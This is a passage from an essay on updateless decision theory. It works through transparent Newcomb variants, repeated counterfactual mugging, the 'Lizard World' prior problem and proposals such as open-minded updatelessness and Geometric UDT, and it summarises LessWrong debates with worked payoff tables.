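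An updating agent in this position can enlarge its model and condition on the code. A UDT agent that enlarges its boundary has to decide how probable the new possibilities were before it saw any of them, though it already knows which one occurred. It could defer to the plan its earlier self would have made, but that self never considered the question. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* asks whether there is a principled way to decide what an agent should leave to its past self and what to its future self, and its author admits to still being somewhat confused about this. In *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, Grant and Quiggin (2008) study a related question for agents of limited rationality whose awareness grows over time. They look for conditions under which such an agent's picture of the world is adequate for a given decision. For a UDT agent, an adequate picture would also have to include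 any predictor whose payments depend on that decision, even one the agent will never meet.

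## An empty transparent box: can the present situation be described on its own?

Transparent Newcomb seems to need little description, because the agent can see everything it might take. The boxes are those from Newcomb's problem, but made of glass. The large box is empty, and the small one contains $1,000, which the agent may take or leave. Before the agent arrived, Omega predicted what the agent would do if it saw that the large box was empty. Omega would have put $1,000,000 in the large box only if it predicted that the agent would leave the small one.

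An updating agent takes the $1,000, since it can see that the alternative is nothing. Even the updating one-boxer does this, because it has already seen that Omega's prediction left the box empty.

A UDT agent compares complete plans, which have one line for an empty large box and another for a full one.

| If the large box is empty | If the large box is full | What Omega does | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
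| Leave the small box | Take both boxes | Fills the large box | $1,001,000 |
| Leave the small box | Take only the large box | Fills the large box | $1,000,000 |
| Take the small box | Either | Leaves the large box empty | $1,000 |

The best plan is to leave the small box if the large one is empty, and to take both if it is full. The separation condition fails because the agent's policy affects what it sees, as it did in the colour-guessing game. The two kinds of agent disagree even without a rival predictor.

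### Planning for a box the agent will never see

If Omega is never wrong, an agent with the best plan always finds the large box full. Its plan for an empty box costs it nothing and earns it the million. One LessWrong commenter gives a more everyday example, in which Omega cooks you a dinner it predicts you will eat. If you would refuse a dish you dislike, Omega never serves it to you.

This is harder to accept when the agent already sees the situation in front of it. Comments on Gary Drescher's LessWrong post *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* discuss a similar case. Omega tells an agent that it and its opponent will make the same choice in a prisoner's dilemma, and the opponent always defects. If the agent cooperates, Omega's statement is false, so an agent that would cooperate can never really be in this position. One commenter thinks the agent should cooperate anyway, writing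 "It's your job to play chicken with the universe and not exist" so that the actual agent can win. Another objects that preferring nonexistence to mutual defection is "not obviously a neutral choice".

Schwarz is blunter about transparent boxes, and calls functional decision theory's advice there "insane". An agent looking at an empty box can't fill it by leaving the $1,000, and no supporter of UDT says it can. Supporters say that agents who plan to leave the $1,000 even if the box is empty usually find a million dollars in it.

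The problem no longer seems paradoxical if Omega sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose its predictions are right 99% of the time. Agents that would leave the small box usually find the large one full and average $990,000, while agents that would take it average $11,000. One leaver in a hundred sees an empty box and gets nothing. Leaving is still the better plan as long as Omega is right more than 50.05% of the time, so UDT gives the same answer when an agent can see an empty box and leave the small one without contradiction.

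### How probable the predictor has to be

All of this assumes that Omega's rule is in force. An empty glass box looks the same if someone simply left it empty. Let r be the prior probability that the predictor is genuine, and suppose that otherwise the large box is empty whatever the agent would do. Suppose too that Omega makes no mistakes and that the agent takes both boxes if it finds the large one full. Leaving the small box when the large one is empty is then worth 1,001,000 · r, and taking it is worth $1,000 whether or not the predictor is genuine. Leaving is better only if

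1,001,000 · r > 1,000,

which means that r must exceed about 0.001.

| r | Leave the small box | Take the small box | UDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $10,010 | $1,000 | leaves it |
| 0.001 | $1,001 | $1,000 | leaves it |
| 0.0005 | $500.50 | $1,000 | takes it |

The threshold is low because the prize is large. If Omega put only $2,000 in the large box, r would have to exceed one third.

Looking at the box doesn't help the agent settle r. If its policy is to take the small box, it sees an empty large box whether or not the predictor is genuine, so it learns nothing about the predictor. An agent whose policy is to leave the small box can rule out a genuine and infallible Omega when it sees an empty large box, because such an Omega would have filled it. At r = 0.01, a UDT agent that sees an empty box can therefore work out that it will get nothing for leaving the $1,000, but it leaves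 the money anyway.

The threshold can also be very high. In a variant of a case by the philosopher Will MacAskill, the agent sees a live bomb in the left box, and taking that box means burning to death. Taking the right box will cover the room in glitter, which will take a few hours to clean up. Omega put the bomb in the left box only if it predicted that the agent would take the right box on seeing a bomb in the left, and its predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion times. Functional decision theory recommends taking the left box, because an agent with that policy almost always finds it empty.

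But someone might have put a bomb in the left box without predicting anything. If death is as bad as a million such afternoons of cleaning, taking the left box is the better policy only if the prior probability of that scenario is below about one in a million. Omega's error rate hardly matters by comparison. The agent is supposed to be certain that Omega's rule is in force, and a UDT agent whose prior made this slightly less certain would take the glitter.

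### What Omega asks about

A common summary of transparent Newcomb, that Omega fills the large box if and only if the agent will leave the small one, describes the rule badly. A participant in the thread on Drescher's post noticed that this condition can be impossible to satisfy. Suppose the agent would take both boxes if the large one were full, and would leave the small one if the large one were empty. If Omega fills the large box, the agent takes both, so the large box should have been empty. If Omega leaves it empty, the agent leaves the small box, so the large one should have been full. If the agent instead leaves the small box when the large one is full and takes it when the large one is empty, both outcomes fit the summary, which doesn't determine which one the agent gets.

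A reply in the thread gives the rule from Drescher's book *Good and Real*, which avoids both problems. Under this rule, Omega simulates the agent seeing a full box, and fills the real box if the simulated agent leaves the small box behind. In the version where Omega asks about an empty box instead, UDT gives the opposite advice to an agent that sees one.

| Omega fills the large box if the agent would leave the small one | UDT if the large box is empty | UDT if the large box is full |
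|---|---|---|
| on seeing the large box empty | leave the small box | take both |
| on seeing the large box full | take the small box | leave the small box |
| in both cases | leave the small box | leave the small box |
| (a half chance for each case in which it would) | leave the small box | leave the small box |

In the second row, the million depends only on how the agent responds to a full box, so the agent loses nothing by planning to take the $1,000 when the large box is empty. It gains $1,000 if the box was going to be empty regardless.

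Abram Demski, a co-author of *Embedded Agency*, lists these variants in the recent essay *Coherent Care* and says that the differences don't matter much on most theories he knows of. They do matter for UDT at the empty box. The essay states the rule in terms of a full box, but has UDT leave the small box when the large one is empty. A reader pointed out that under the stated rule, an agent facing an empty box should obviously take the money. The reader was right, and the mistake is instructive because the agent sees the same two boxes in either game.

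### Decision-points and decision problems

The essay's main argument is about what a decision problem is, and it doesn't depend on which variant one picks. Demski describes three attitudes to decision theory. On the "advice stance", decision theory is the study of good advice, and the best theory gives the best advice to people facing the broadest variety of choices. On the design stance, it is about building decision procedures that choose well. On the naturalist stance, it describes agents found in the world, and we should judge a theory by how well it helps us understand them.

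Someone who takes the advice stance usually thinks of a problem as what Demski calls a decision-point, which is a subjective state and a set of available actions. The subjective state contains the agent's present probabilities and utilities, and for CDT also some information about causes. In the empty-box case, the agent is certain that the large box is empty and can take $1,000 or leave it. Given only that, the better advice is plainly to take it.

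Demski thinks this leaves out too much, even when the agent has only one decision to make. He defines a decision procedure as a function from decision-points to actions, and a decision problem as a function, possibly a random one, from a decision procedure to a world. The resulting world can depend on what the procedure outputs at several decision-points, including some that never arise in that world, but not on the procedure's source code. One can then compare procedures by the average utility of the worlds they produce in the same problem. In the version where Omega asks about an empty box, a procedure that takes the small box produces a world with $1,000, and one that leaves it produces a world with $1 million.

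With this definition, we can ask whether an agent fits into a problem. Demski contrasts transparent Newcomb with the Smoking Lesion, a standard problem where a genetic lesion tends to cause both smoking and cancer, but smoking does not cause cancer. Under CDT, an agent who enjoys smoking should therefore smoke. But an agent that knows it follows CDT expects agents like itself to smoke whether or not they have the lesion. So it can't believe both that the statistics linking the lesion to smoking are true and that they apply to itself.

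In Demski's terms, the Smoking Lesion is miscalibrated for CDT, because the probabilities it supplies don't match what happens when a CDT agent is in it. He proposes a condition called observation calibration. Each time the problem calls the procedure, it supplies an observation, and the probabilities in the subjective state must equal the true probabilities given that observation. The condition doesn't apply to observations with probability zero, so Omega can ask about an empty box that the agent will never see.

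One reader had the opposite intuition and found the Smoking Lesion the better defined of the two. The correlation between smoking and cancer is imperfect, which leaves the agent some freedom, whereas a perfect and honest Omega seems to rule out some of the agent's options in advance. This is a reasonable complaint about an infallible Omega, but it doesn't apply to one that is right 99% of the time, and UDT recommends the same plan in that case.

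Demski also considers a stricter condition, under which an agent in Omega's imagination must allow that it might be imaginary. An agent that sees an apparently empty box could then have a reason to leave the $1,000 while still updating, much like the agent that might be in a rehearsal of the card game. Demski prefers observation calibration because it seems to cover more problems, and because the stricter condition has to assume a view of how an agent should reason about which copy of itself it is. He admits that he could come to think the two are equally general.

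### A cost that Demski grants

If observation-calibrated problems are the right test and average utility is the right score, UDT is optimal. But Demski adds that, although each such problem has an optimal UDT procedure, no single procedure is optimal for all of them. The agent isn't given a problem's prior when it has to decide, so it has to supply one. He calls this "a real cost of UDT".

A short proof uses two versions of the card game, one in which p(M) is 0.8 and another in which it is 0.6. In both, an agent that sees a red card is certain that it is in M and has the same two answers available, so it faces the same decision-point. A decision procedure is a function of the decision-point, so it must give the same answer in both versions. But "red" earns more on average in the first and "blue" earns more in the second, so either answer is suboptimal in one of them.

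CDT and evidential decision theory (EDT), which compares options by what they would be evidence for, meet what Demski calls a higher standard. Their recommendations depend only on the decision-point, though they may be optimal for fewer problems. He thinks needing a prior is a minor drawback for UDT if one's notion of an agent already includes one, as AIXI's does. Another remedy is to include the prior in the subjective state, alongside the agent's current probabilities. One procedure could then return "red" at 0.8 and "blue" at 0.6, but the decision-point would now include the probability of a game that the agent knows it isn't playing.

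Some philosophers would say that UDT and the updating theories don't compete, because UDT evaluates policies and the others evaluate acts. One can then consistently hold that leaving the $1,000 is the best policy and taking it is the best act. Demski disagrees. He argues that an agent is a collection of decisions with some shared purpose, and that good advice shouldn't make those decisions work against each other. He does allow for an agent that refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging because it cares only about the world where the coin landed as it actually did. Such an agent treats the outcome of the toss as part of what it values, and an agent that treated every fact this way would update completely. Demski says he hasn't fully worked this out.

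The argument about shared purpose gives an agent a reason to choose from a standpoint common to all its decisions, but it doesn't determine r at that standpoint. Within a thought experiment, calibration determines r, because Demski's decision problems have objective probabilities that the agent's beliefs must match. Demski concedes that real agents can be deeply mistaken about their circumstances, and that calibration is a placeholder for a better account of how they learn.

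### Is UDT more sensitive to its prior than other theories?

Two commenters under the Nomega post disagreed about how much this dependence sets UDT apart. The first called UDT "hugely sensitive to the prior" and thought that the prior matters much less for CDT and EDT, so asking what UDT does in a particular problem is very different from asking what another theory does. The commenter still defended the usual practice of assuming that the agent faces one specific problem and that nothing else in its prior has a contrary effect. The commenter considered this the most useful way to ask, as long as people remember that there may be other influences.

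The second commenter replied that CDT and EDT also depend on their priors, but people are more used to idealizing them. Someone who writes down a prior for a CDT agent covers only the situation under discussion and doesn't think of this as a special assumption. A workable model of UDT can do the same if it doesn't let the agent give up its knowledge of the situation, so that the prior doesn't become a model of all possible situations. The commenter compared an outside predictor to a funding agency that won't pay for an experiment unless the results look politically acceptable. This will influence unscrupulous experimenters who know about it, but a model of the experiment shouldn't include such influences, even though they occur.

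The first commenter is right about the theories themselves. When r drops from 0.01 to 0.0005, a UDT agent at the empty box changes its choice, while an updating agent takes the $1,000 at both values. The updating agent is also sensitive to possibilities, but only to those that fit what it sees, such as the God who dislikes apple-eating.

The reply is more persuasive as advice about building models, but "the situation" can mean two things here. If the agent's fixed knowledge of its situation includes the large box being empty, the $1,000 is the only money at stake, and UDT takes it. If that knowledge includes Omega's rule but leaves the contents of the box open, UDT leaves the $1,000. Neither model includes other kinds of situation. The convention P(X) = 1 and the boundary event don't settle which model to use, because someone still has to decide whether the empty box is part of X or inside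 the boundary. If Omega is infallible, an agent can't put both the rule and the empty box into X and then consider leaving the $1,000, because that policy would make X false.

The funding agency also resembles Omega. It decides whether there will be an experiment based on what the experimenters would report, just as Omega decides whether there will be an empty box based on what the agent would do. A rule against modelling any unseen influence that responds to the agent's policy would exclude the unwanted ones, but it would also remove the predictor from transparent Newcomb. The modeller has to exclude some of these influences and keep others, and can't tell which from the empty box alone.

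### Three ways to write the problem down

The shortest description gives only the present payoffs. The large box is empty, the small one contains $1,000, and the agent may take the small box or leave it. This is enough to predict that an updating agent that cares only about money will take the $1,000. It isn't enough to determine UDT's choice, because the same description fits every row of the table of Omega's rules, as well as a room with no predictor.

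A longer description adds the rule, including what the agent sees in the case Omega asks about. It is still local, since it mentions only the present situation and how it came about. UDT's answer follows if the agent's prior gives the rule probability one. It also follows if r is known to be above 0.001 and nothing else in the prior depends on the choice, but the description doesn't include r.

The third option is a world program of the kind Dai uses. For the version in which Omega asks about an empty box, it could look like this:

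```
genuine = (a random number between 0 and 1 is below r)
if genuine and agent("empty") == "leave":
    large = 1000000
    view = "full"
else:
    large = 0
    view = "empty"
if agent(view) == "take":
    return large + 1000
else:
    return large
```

The program calls the agent in two places, first for Omega's prediction and then for the agent's actual choice. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the agent finds every call with the input it has received and chooses the output with the best overall consequences. An agent that has received "empty" finds both calls. An updating agent considers only the second, and by then the program has set the variable "large" to zero.

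Simplifying such a program can change the problem, because what the agent would do in an unreachable branch can decide which branch it reaches. If r is 1, an agent that leaves the small box never reaches the second call with the input "empty", so that part looks like dead code. In the thread on Drescher's post, one participant shortened a program for a related puzzle because a branch seemed unreachable, and another advised translating the problem directly "without trying to optimize it", which is also good advice for transparent Newcomb.

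The program fixes UDT's answer once r has a value, but it is no longer a local description, because its first line gives a probability to a different kind of situation, one with an empty box and no predictor. Deleting that line and the condition that the predictor be genuine leaves a program for the genuine Omega alone. That program is equivalent to the second description, and it settles the answer only for an agent that is sure it is in that program. One could also write a separate program for the box that is always empty and give the two programs the weights r and 1 − r, as Dai does with uncertainty about the world. The expected payoffs are the same as before, and the agent still needs r to set the weights.

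### When two programs fit the same story

A participant in the discussion of Drescher's post had a more basic worry about world programs. One might write a program in which Omega's prediction calls a fixed copy of the agent instead of the agent itself. In the program above, the second line would become

```
if genuine and copy("empty") == "leave":
```

and nothing else would change. If the agent and the copy really are the same, both programs pay out the same amount. They differ over what would happen if the agent answered differently. Suppose that the copy takes the small box and that r is 1. According to the original program, an agent that left the small box would get $1,001,000. According to the revised one, it would get nothing, because the copy's answer has already left the large box empty. UDT applied to the revised program takes the $1,000, just as CDT does.

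The participant agreed that the original program was the right one, but wanted to know why. If UDT's answer depends on how someone writes the program, and the writer has already decided that the prediction varies with the choice, the theory may be circular.

Someone replied that the world program is part of the problem's description, not its analysis. If a story can be translated into several world programs, they must all give the same output for every combination of inputs, or the problem is underspecified. The same person noted that every problem in game theory is underspecified by this standard, since it contains an opponent one knows little about. The participant answered that the physical facts were fully specified and that a decision theory's main job is to work out what would follow from a different choice, so it was the solution that was underspecified. The reply was that the revised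 program describes a different situation, in which Omega predicts somebody else.

The test of equivalence is useful for finding ambiguous descriptions. One is the loose summary of Omega's rule, which fits both programs where the rule concerns a full box and programs where it concerns an empty one. Another is any description that omits r, since programs with different values of r give different expected payoffs for the same policy. In both cases, adding a sentence or a number to the story removes the ambiguity, and supporters of CDT and UDT can agree on what to add.

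The fixed copy is different, because the two sides could agree completely about r and still write different programs, each thinking its own is the faithful translation of the story. Calling the story underspecified correctly identifies this disagreement but doesn't resolve it. A supporter of UDT can say that Omega predicts this agent, whatever it turns out to do, and that a program with a fixed copy fails to express that. A supporter of CDT will answer that the prediction is already fixed by the time the agent looks into the box.

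Another LessWrong discussion was about whether the program should take the agent as input or contain it. In one common formulation, the program takes no input because the agent is part of the world. A critic objected that this allows silly problems, such as a world that pays a dollar if the agent's source code is a prime number. The reply was that the real world is like that too, since human minds run inside the universe they are trying to affect. Demski's definition fits the critic's view, since a decision problem takes the procedure as input and can only query it.

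When a program takes the agent as an input, one can find out what would happen with a different agent by inserting another procedure and running the program again. A person facing an empty glass box has no such program. They have the box, the $1,000 and Omega's account of how the boxes came to be as they are. A UDT agent in their place would also need to know how likely it considered such accounts to be true before it heard one.

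## A mugging repeated every day: whose prior counts, and can it be learned?

An agent that met Omega often could learn how much to trust it, but UDT would keep using the agent's initial probability. Demski's *in defense of open minded udt* argues that this is a serious fault in the theory, beginning with a version of counterfactual mugging that never ends.

### The same coin every week

The first meeting follows the usual rules: Omega's fair coin has come up tails, and Omega asks for $100. A week later Omega asks for another $100 because of the same toss, and says it will do so every week forever. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have simulated what the agent does after tails and paid the agent $10,000 for each week in which the simulated agent handed over $100. Demski assumes that the agent can afford the payments and that its utility is linear in money. He also assumes that later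 money counts for less, which keeps the total over endless weeks finite.

Let a dollar next week be worth δ dollars now, with δ below 1, and call the first week week 0. A policy of paying in some set of weeks is then worth

4,950 · Σ δᵗ,

where the sum runs over the weeks t in which the agent pays. Each of those weeks adds a positive amount, so the best policy is to pay every time. If δ is 0.999, the total is $4.95 million, a thousand times the value of a single mugging. The endless game therefore has the same structure as the single one. "Pay forever" and "refuse forever" replace "pay" and "refuse", every payoff grows by the same factor, and policies of paying only in some weeks fall in between. One commenter remarked that Omega might as well come once and ask for a recurring payment.

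After a hundred weeks the agent has handed over $10,000 and received nothing. Demski expects many readers who would have paid once to feel like fools by then. But the agent planned for everything that has happened, so UDT gives it no reason to stop. Some of the essay's readers were happy to go on paying, and Demski later admitted that the example works only on people who already half agree with him.

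For anyone still willing to pay, he replaces the coin with a binary digit of π, using the same digit every week. The other outcome is now mathematically impossible, and the agent could work out the digit for itself. UDT still pays if its prior gives the favourable value a probability above 1/101. But *Embedded Agency* points out that an ordinary probability distribution gives every logical truth a probability of one. An agent with such a prior would have known the digit before Omega's first visit and would refuse from the start. To pay, the agent needs a prior from before it did the arithmetic. How to combine UDT with uncertainty about logic is an open problem.

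One commenter would always pay in the coin case but leaned towards never paying in the digit case. Another proposed a general rule of this kind, that agents should stick to their priors about physics but learn about logic. That rule would settle the digit case, but it wouldn't help with Demski's main example, which is about where the agent lives.

### The prior that comes with the problem

People who say that UDT pays Omega usually set the agent's prior equal to the probabilities in the problem statement. For Newcomb's problem, they can copy the description almost directly. The mugging takes more work because the story says the coin fell tails, and they have to turn that back into even odds before applying UDT. Demski thinks this step deserves much more study. Taken literally, the setup describes an agent that comes into existence with the right prior and immediately meets Omega.

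A more realistic agent has already learned a fair amount about the world, including good evidence that it now faces Omega's game. Thought experiments sometimes supply this evidence as a backstory in which Omega has made predictions on Earth for years and never got one wrong. That evidence is enough for an updating agent to decide. A UDT agent also needs its original prior to contain nothing else that would affect the choice, and Demski finds this implausible if the prior is broad.

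He imagines a prior that gives the agent a 50% chance of ending up in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards value updating for its own sake. They greatly reward anyone whose policy is to act as an updating agent would, except in response to this reward, which is itself a counterfactual mugging. The agent finds itself on Earth, where Omega asks for $100. If the lizards' reward is worth more than $4,950, a UDT agent refuses to pay.

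The lizards are much like Nomega, except that they have a motive. Repeating the mugging raises the reward they have to offer. With δ at 0.999, a single reward has to exceed $4.95 million to make the agent refuse Omega every week. If the lizards also pay weekly, the threshold is again $4,950 a week.

Leaving the lizards out of the prior isn't a general solution, because an agent needs a broad prior to learn what kind of world it is in. A commenter objected that lizards matter only if they outweigh the anti-lizards who reward the opposite. Demski had written that a UDT agent with a broad prior will probably not learn, and he agreed that this was overstated. His revised claim is that, unless somebody designs the prior to prevent it, there will probably be many situations in which other possibilities influence the agent more than what it knows about its actual situation. The coloured cards example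 supports this weaker claim, because a small mismatch between opposing scenarios was enough to change the answer.

### What evidence can repair

An updating agent can recover from a prior like this one. Suppose the lizards have disguised their world so well that each day's observations are only twice as probable on Earth as in Lizard World. Starting from one to one, the odds in favour of Earth double every day and exceed a million to one after twenty days. A UDT agent still compares its policies using the original one-to-one odds on the twentieth day and every day after.

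A UDT agent can still respond to evidence, as it does with the draws from Dai's urn. One critic of the idea that UDT is afraid of information described learning as just reacting to new information as your past self would have wanted. But the lizards' reward depends on what the agent would do on Earth after any amount of evidence that it is there. With more evidence, a different part of the agent's plan applies, and the reward depends on that part too.

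*Embedded Agency* describes how updating limits the harm a bad prior can do to predictions. If a Bayesian predictor gives hypothesis h a prior probability π(h), its total logarithmic score never falls more than log(1/π(h)) behind h's, however much data comes in. For a hypothesis with a prior of one in a million, the limit is about 13.8 in natural logarithms. There is no such limit on what a UDT agent can lose on Earth because of the lizards. If Omega tosses a new coin every week, refusing to pay costs the agent an average of $4,950 each time.

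The guarantee covers only predictions, not actions. It holds even if the prior gives the truth no weight, but it only compares the predictor with hypotheses in the prior, which may all predict badly. With some priors, an updating agent even moves further from the truth with every observation, but those priors are wrong about what the agent will see. By contrast, the UDT agent's prior can lead to excellent predictions about Earth and still make the agent act for the benefit of Lizard World.

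Demski thinks the problem of a Bayesian who believes in a God who dislikes apple-eating is more tractable, because designers have ways to deal with it that don't work on the lizards. He had in mind agents that learn from rewards or approval, perhaps given only some of the time. An updating agent lowers the weight of a hypothesis that predicts the wrong feedback, whereas a UDT agent's prior keeps its original weights.

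Lizard World might be improbable if its description had to single out Earth, but Demski answered that the description need not mention Earth, because the lizards could reward behaviour in many worlds. If utility has an upper limit, spreading the reward over many worlds arguably leaves less of it for what the agent does on Earth. But the lizards could reward only agents who refuse muggings in every world, and then a single payment on Earth would forfeit the whole reward.

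The commenter who had raised the apple example doubted that the trouble had much to do with learning. They saw working out what priors are and what they should contain as a task for philosophy, at least if priors aren't entirely subjective. Demski agreed that the two problems are close. They can differ in practice, though, because reflection can change a prior without any new observation. For example, someone might conclude that Lizard World never deserved 50% and correct the figure without treating the sight of Earth as evidence against Lizard World.

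### Revising the prior without updating

Nobody can assign a weight, even on reflection, to a possibility nobody has thought of. As *Embedded Agency* points out, an agent that is part of the world is smaller than the world and can't represent every possibility, so it has to be able to think of new ones after its earlier self has chosen the policy.

*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) proposes a way for updateless agents to handle possibilities they hadn't considered. When a new possibility occurs to a closed-minded agent, it keeps to its plan, whereas an open-minded agent goes back to "time 0", the point from which it judges its policies, and asks what prior it should have had there if it had known of the possibility. From then on, it follows the best policy under that prior that is consistent with what it has already done. The agent may change its list of scenarios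 and their starting weights, but it doesn't condition those weights on what it has observed.

Their example is a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor, in which the predictor moves first. Alice loses 10 if both dare and crash, 1 if she swerves when the predictor dares, and nothing if she dares and the predictor swerves. A normal predictor foresees her policy and dares only if she would then swerve. Alice knows of no other kind, so she plans to dare whatever the predictor does. Then the predictor dares, and it occurs to her that some predictors might be crazy and dare no matter what.

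Let c be the probability she should have assigned at time 0 to facing a crazy predictor. If she always dares, she loses 10c on average. If she swerves whenever the predictor dares, she loses 1, because both kinds of predictor will dare against that policy. She should therefore swerve if c is above 1/10.

| c | Always dare | Swerve if the predictor dares | Open-minded Alice | Closed-minded Alice | Updating Alice |
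|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.5 | −1 | dares | dares | swerves |
| 0.50 | −5 | −1 | swerves | dares | swerves |

In the row with c at 0.05, the open-minded agent refuses to update on the predictor's move. Alice can see that the predictor has dared, so she will crash unless she swerves. She dares anyway, because that policy looked better at time 0.

Open-mindedness makes Alice exploitable. If a normal predictor foresees that she will settle on a c of 0.5 and swerve, he can dare in order to make her consider crazy predictors. She then loses 1 to someone who would have swerved for a closed-minded Alice. Macé and colleagues also define a version that keeps the old plan whenever revising it would make the agent exploitable in this way, but an Alice who follows it crashes into every crazy predictor. They prefer the exploitable version, which does better under the revised prior, with an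 average loss of 1 instead of 5.

Their model doesn't specify how Alice should arrive at c. She could treat the two kinds of predictor as equally likely, which gives 0.5, or think about what sort of evolutionary process would produce them, which might give much less than 1/10. Under reverse Bayesianism, a popular rule in philosophy, she would preserve the ratios between the probabilities of things she had already thought of. But the rule doesn't determine the weight of the new possibility, which is the number she needs. New awareness also doesn't help an agent that has already thought of Lizard World, unless the agent may also revise its principles for setting priors. Macé and colleagues think this is plausible but leave it for later work.

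### Updating late

LessWrong's reference page *Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2026) uses the name more broadly, for attempts to let an agent change some of its probabilities without fully updating on evidence. Demski's essay, which is part of this wider project, considers letting the agent update on its observations after a delay.

He calls the condition Eventual Learning. Let Pₙ be the beliefs the agent would have after updating on its first n observations. At time t, the agent follows UDT with the prior P_f(t), where f(t) grows without limit. If f(t) equals t, the agent updates in the ordinary way, and if f(t) stayed at zero, it would follow UDT with its original prior. Demski wants the prior to change more slowly than it would under full updating.

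Suppose, for example, that in week t the agent uses the beliefs it would have had after t/100 weeks, rounded down. If its original prior favours paying Omega, it pays for 99 weeks. In week 100, it updates on what it saw in week 1, including the coin landing tails, and stops paying. If Omega tosses a new coin every week, the agent's beliefs never include the latest toss, so it continues to pay after tails and collects $10,000 about half the time. It also stops caring about the lizards once it has updated on being on Earth. Demski wants the agent to behave this way in all three cases.

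The delay has a cost by the standard of the original prior. With δ at 0.999, paying for 99 weeks is worth about $467,000 and paying forever is worth $4.95 million, so at the start the agent would want to bind itself to go on paying. In Demski's essay, an imaginary critic objects that an agent that updates has an incentive to turn itself into one that doesn't. Demski replies that nobody has proved that UDT agents would leave themselves unmodified either, and that one with a broad prior would probably rewrite itself out of ignorance. This is a fair point against UDT, but it doesn't change the difference of about $4.5 million between the two policies. Demski says he isn't necessarily endorsing Eventual Learning as a rule of rationality, and uses it mainly to show how UDT can fail to learn.

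The alternative is to keep UDT and choose a prior that avoids the problem. Demski requires that, for every n, there be a time after which all the agent's decisions are also best according to Pₙ. The prior would have to limit how much the payoffs in one scenario depend on what the agent does in others. The critic asks why the real world should fit such a limit. Demski concedes that Lizard World could be real, but compares the limit to the assumption, common in learning theory, that the environment contains no irreversible traps. People make that assumption because they can't show that exploration is rational without it. It is an open question whether any prior can be broad enough and still limit this dependence enough.

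Demski also considers treating the scenarios as parties to a bargain. In a toy version, Omega comes five times, the agent starts with $500, and it maximizes the product of its final wealth after heads and after tails. Paying twice gives the highest product, 20,500 × 300, or 6.15 million. Paying three times gives slightly less, and paying all five times, as plain UDT would, gives zero. But the toy version assumes that both sides end with nothing if they can't agree. If each side would keep its $500, the tails side would never agree to pay, since it gets nothing in return.

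Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) makes this a definite rule. It divides the prior into hypotheses, takes the updating agent's policy as the fallback, and chooses the policy with the largest product of gains over that fallback. In the coloured-card game, the fallback is to say "red" when shown a red card. If M and C are separate hypotheses, M loses $10 when the agent says "blue" and gains nothing, so the agent keeps to the fallback whatever the weights. The lizards are harder to exclude, because they reward the fallback itself and would lose if the agent paid Omega. The result also depends on how one divides the prior. A hypothesis that includes both sides of Omega's coin gains from paying, but if heads and tails are separate hypotheses, tails only loses.

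### Which prior is the correct one

The critic in Demski's dialogue thinks an agent must trust its own prior, since priors are subjective. Demski asks what prior the critic would give an AI that runs UDT and already has the correct human utility function. The critic would use humanity's own prior, but people don't know exactly what it is. Suppose they have narrowed it down to two candidates, and an AI that forever treated these as equally likely would cause a catastrophe by the standards of the right one. The critic agrees that the AI should find out which is right and update. Demski replies that people are in the same position as this AI, because they are still working out which prior they endorse.

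A commenter objected that ordinary UDT can learn such things, since its policy can depend on what it finds out. Demski answered with the example of an agent that is unsure whether rainbows or puppies are valuable. It gives each hypothesis a probability of one half and will discover which is true. Filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows matter, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if puppies matter. Demski then supposed that the hypotheses are "nosy neighbors", meaning that each assigns as much value to what happens in the other's world as to what happens in its own.

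| Policy | Hypotheses value only their own world | Hypotheses value both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Make what matters in the actual world | 95 | 95 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make the other thing | 0 | 95 |

If the hypotheses value only their own worlds, the agent learns what matters and makes it, as the commenter said. But if they are nosy, and also value what happens in other worlds, the agent makes rainbows even after discovering that puppies are what matters. The commenter wasn't sure that nosy hypotheses made sense. Demski thought they might not, but said that a broad prior contains a lot of nonsense, which is hard to rule out without learning.

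It is also unclear what would make a prior correct. The most accurate prior for the original mugging gives tails a probability of one, because the coin did fall tails, and a UDT agent with that prior refuses to pay. Calling even odds correct therefore requires some standard other than accuracy. Demski suggests that a toss is fair if it fits naturally into a sequence of tosses that come up heads about half the time, with no further pattern that the agent could exploit. This standard is sensible for coins, but there is no obvious sequence of worlds from which to estimate how often agents end up among lizards.

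A LessWrong writer who had worked with Demski on these questions doubts there is a general solution. Learning a fact helps an agent in some situations, but in others the agent does better if its actions don't depend on that fact. The agent's prior determines which kind of situation matters more. The agent can't avoid this by learning everything and then deciding which facts to use, because that decision would already depend on what it had learned. The writer distinguishes solving the problem for all priors, which would require never updating, from solving it for our own prior, which may be possible if most facts are safe to learn. Solving it for our own prior would be enough for people who give Lizard World very little weight, but it wouldn't show that someone who gives it 50% has made a mistake.

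Another writer has some sympathy for following the policy one would have committed to, but doesn't know what state of knowledge to judge the policy from. It could be the agent's state just before the toss, its state in childhood, or some state before birth in which even arithmetic is uncertain. Many people now reject religious beliefs they held as children, and they wouldn't want those beliefs to determine what they do as adults. A much cleverer version of the child might choose better, but it would also have to forget certain things, such as the digit of π in Omega's game. There may never have been a time when the agent knew about the game but not the digit. If it had looked up the digit before Omega's first visit, it would never have held a prior that favors paying.
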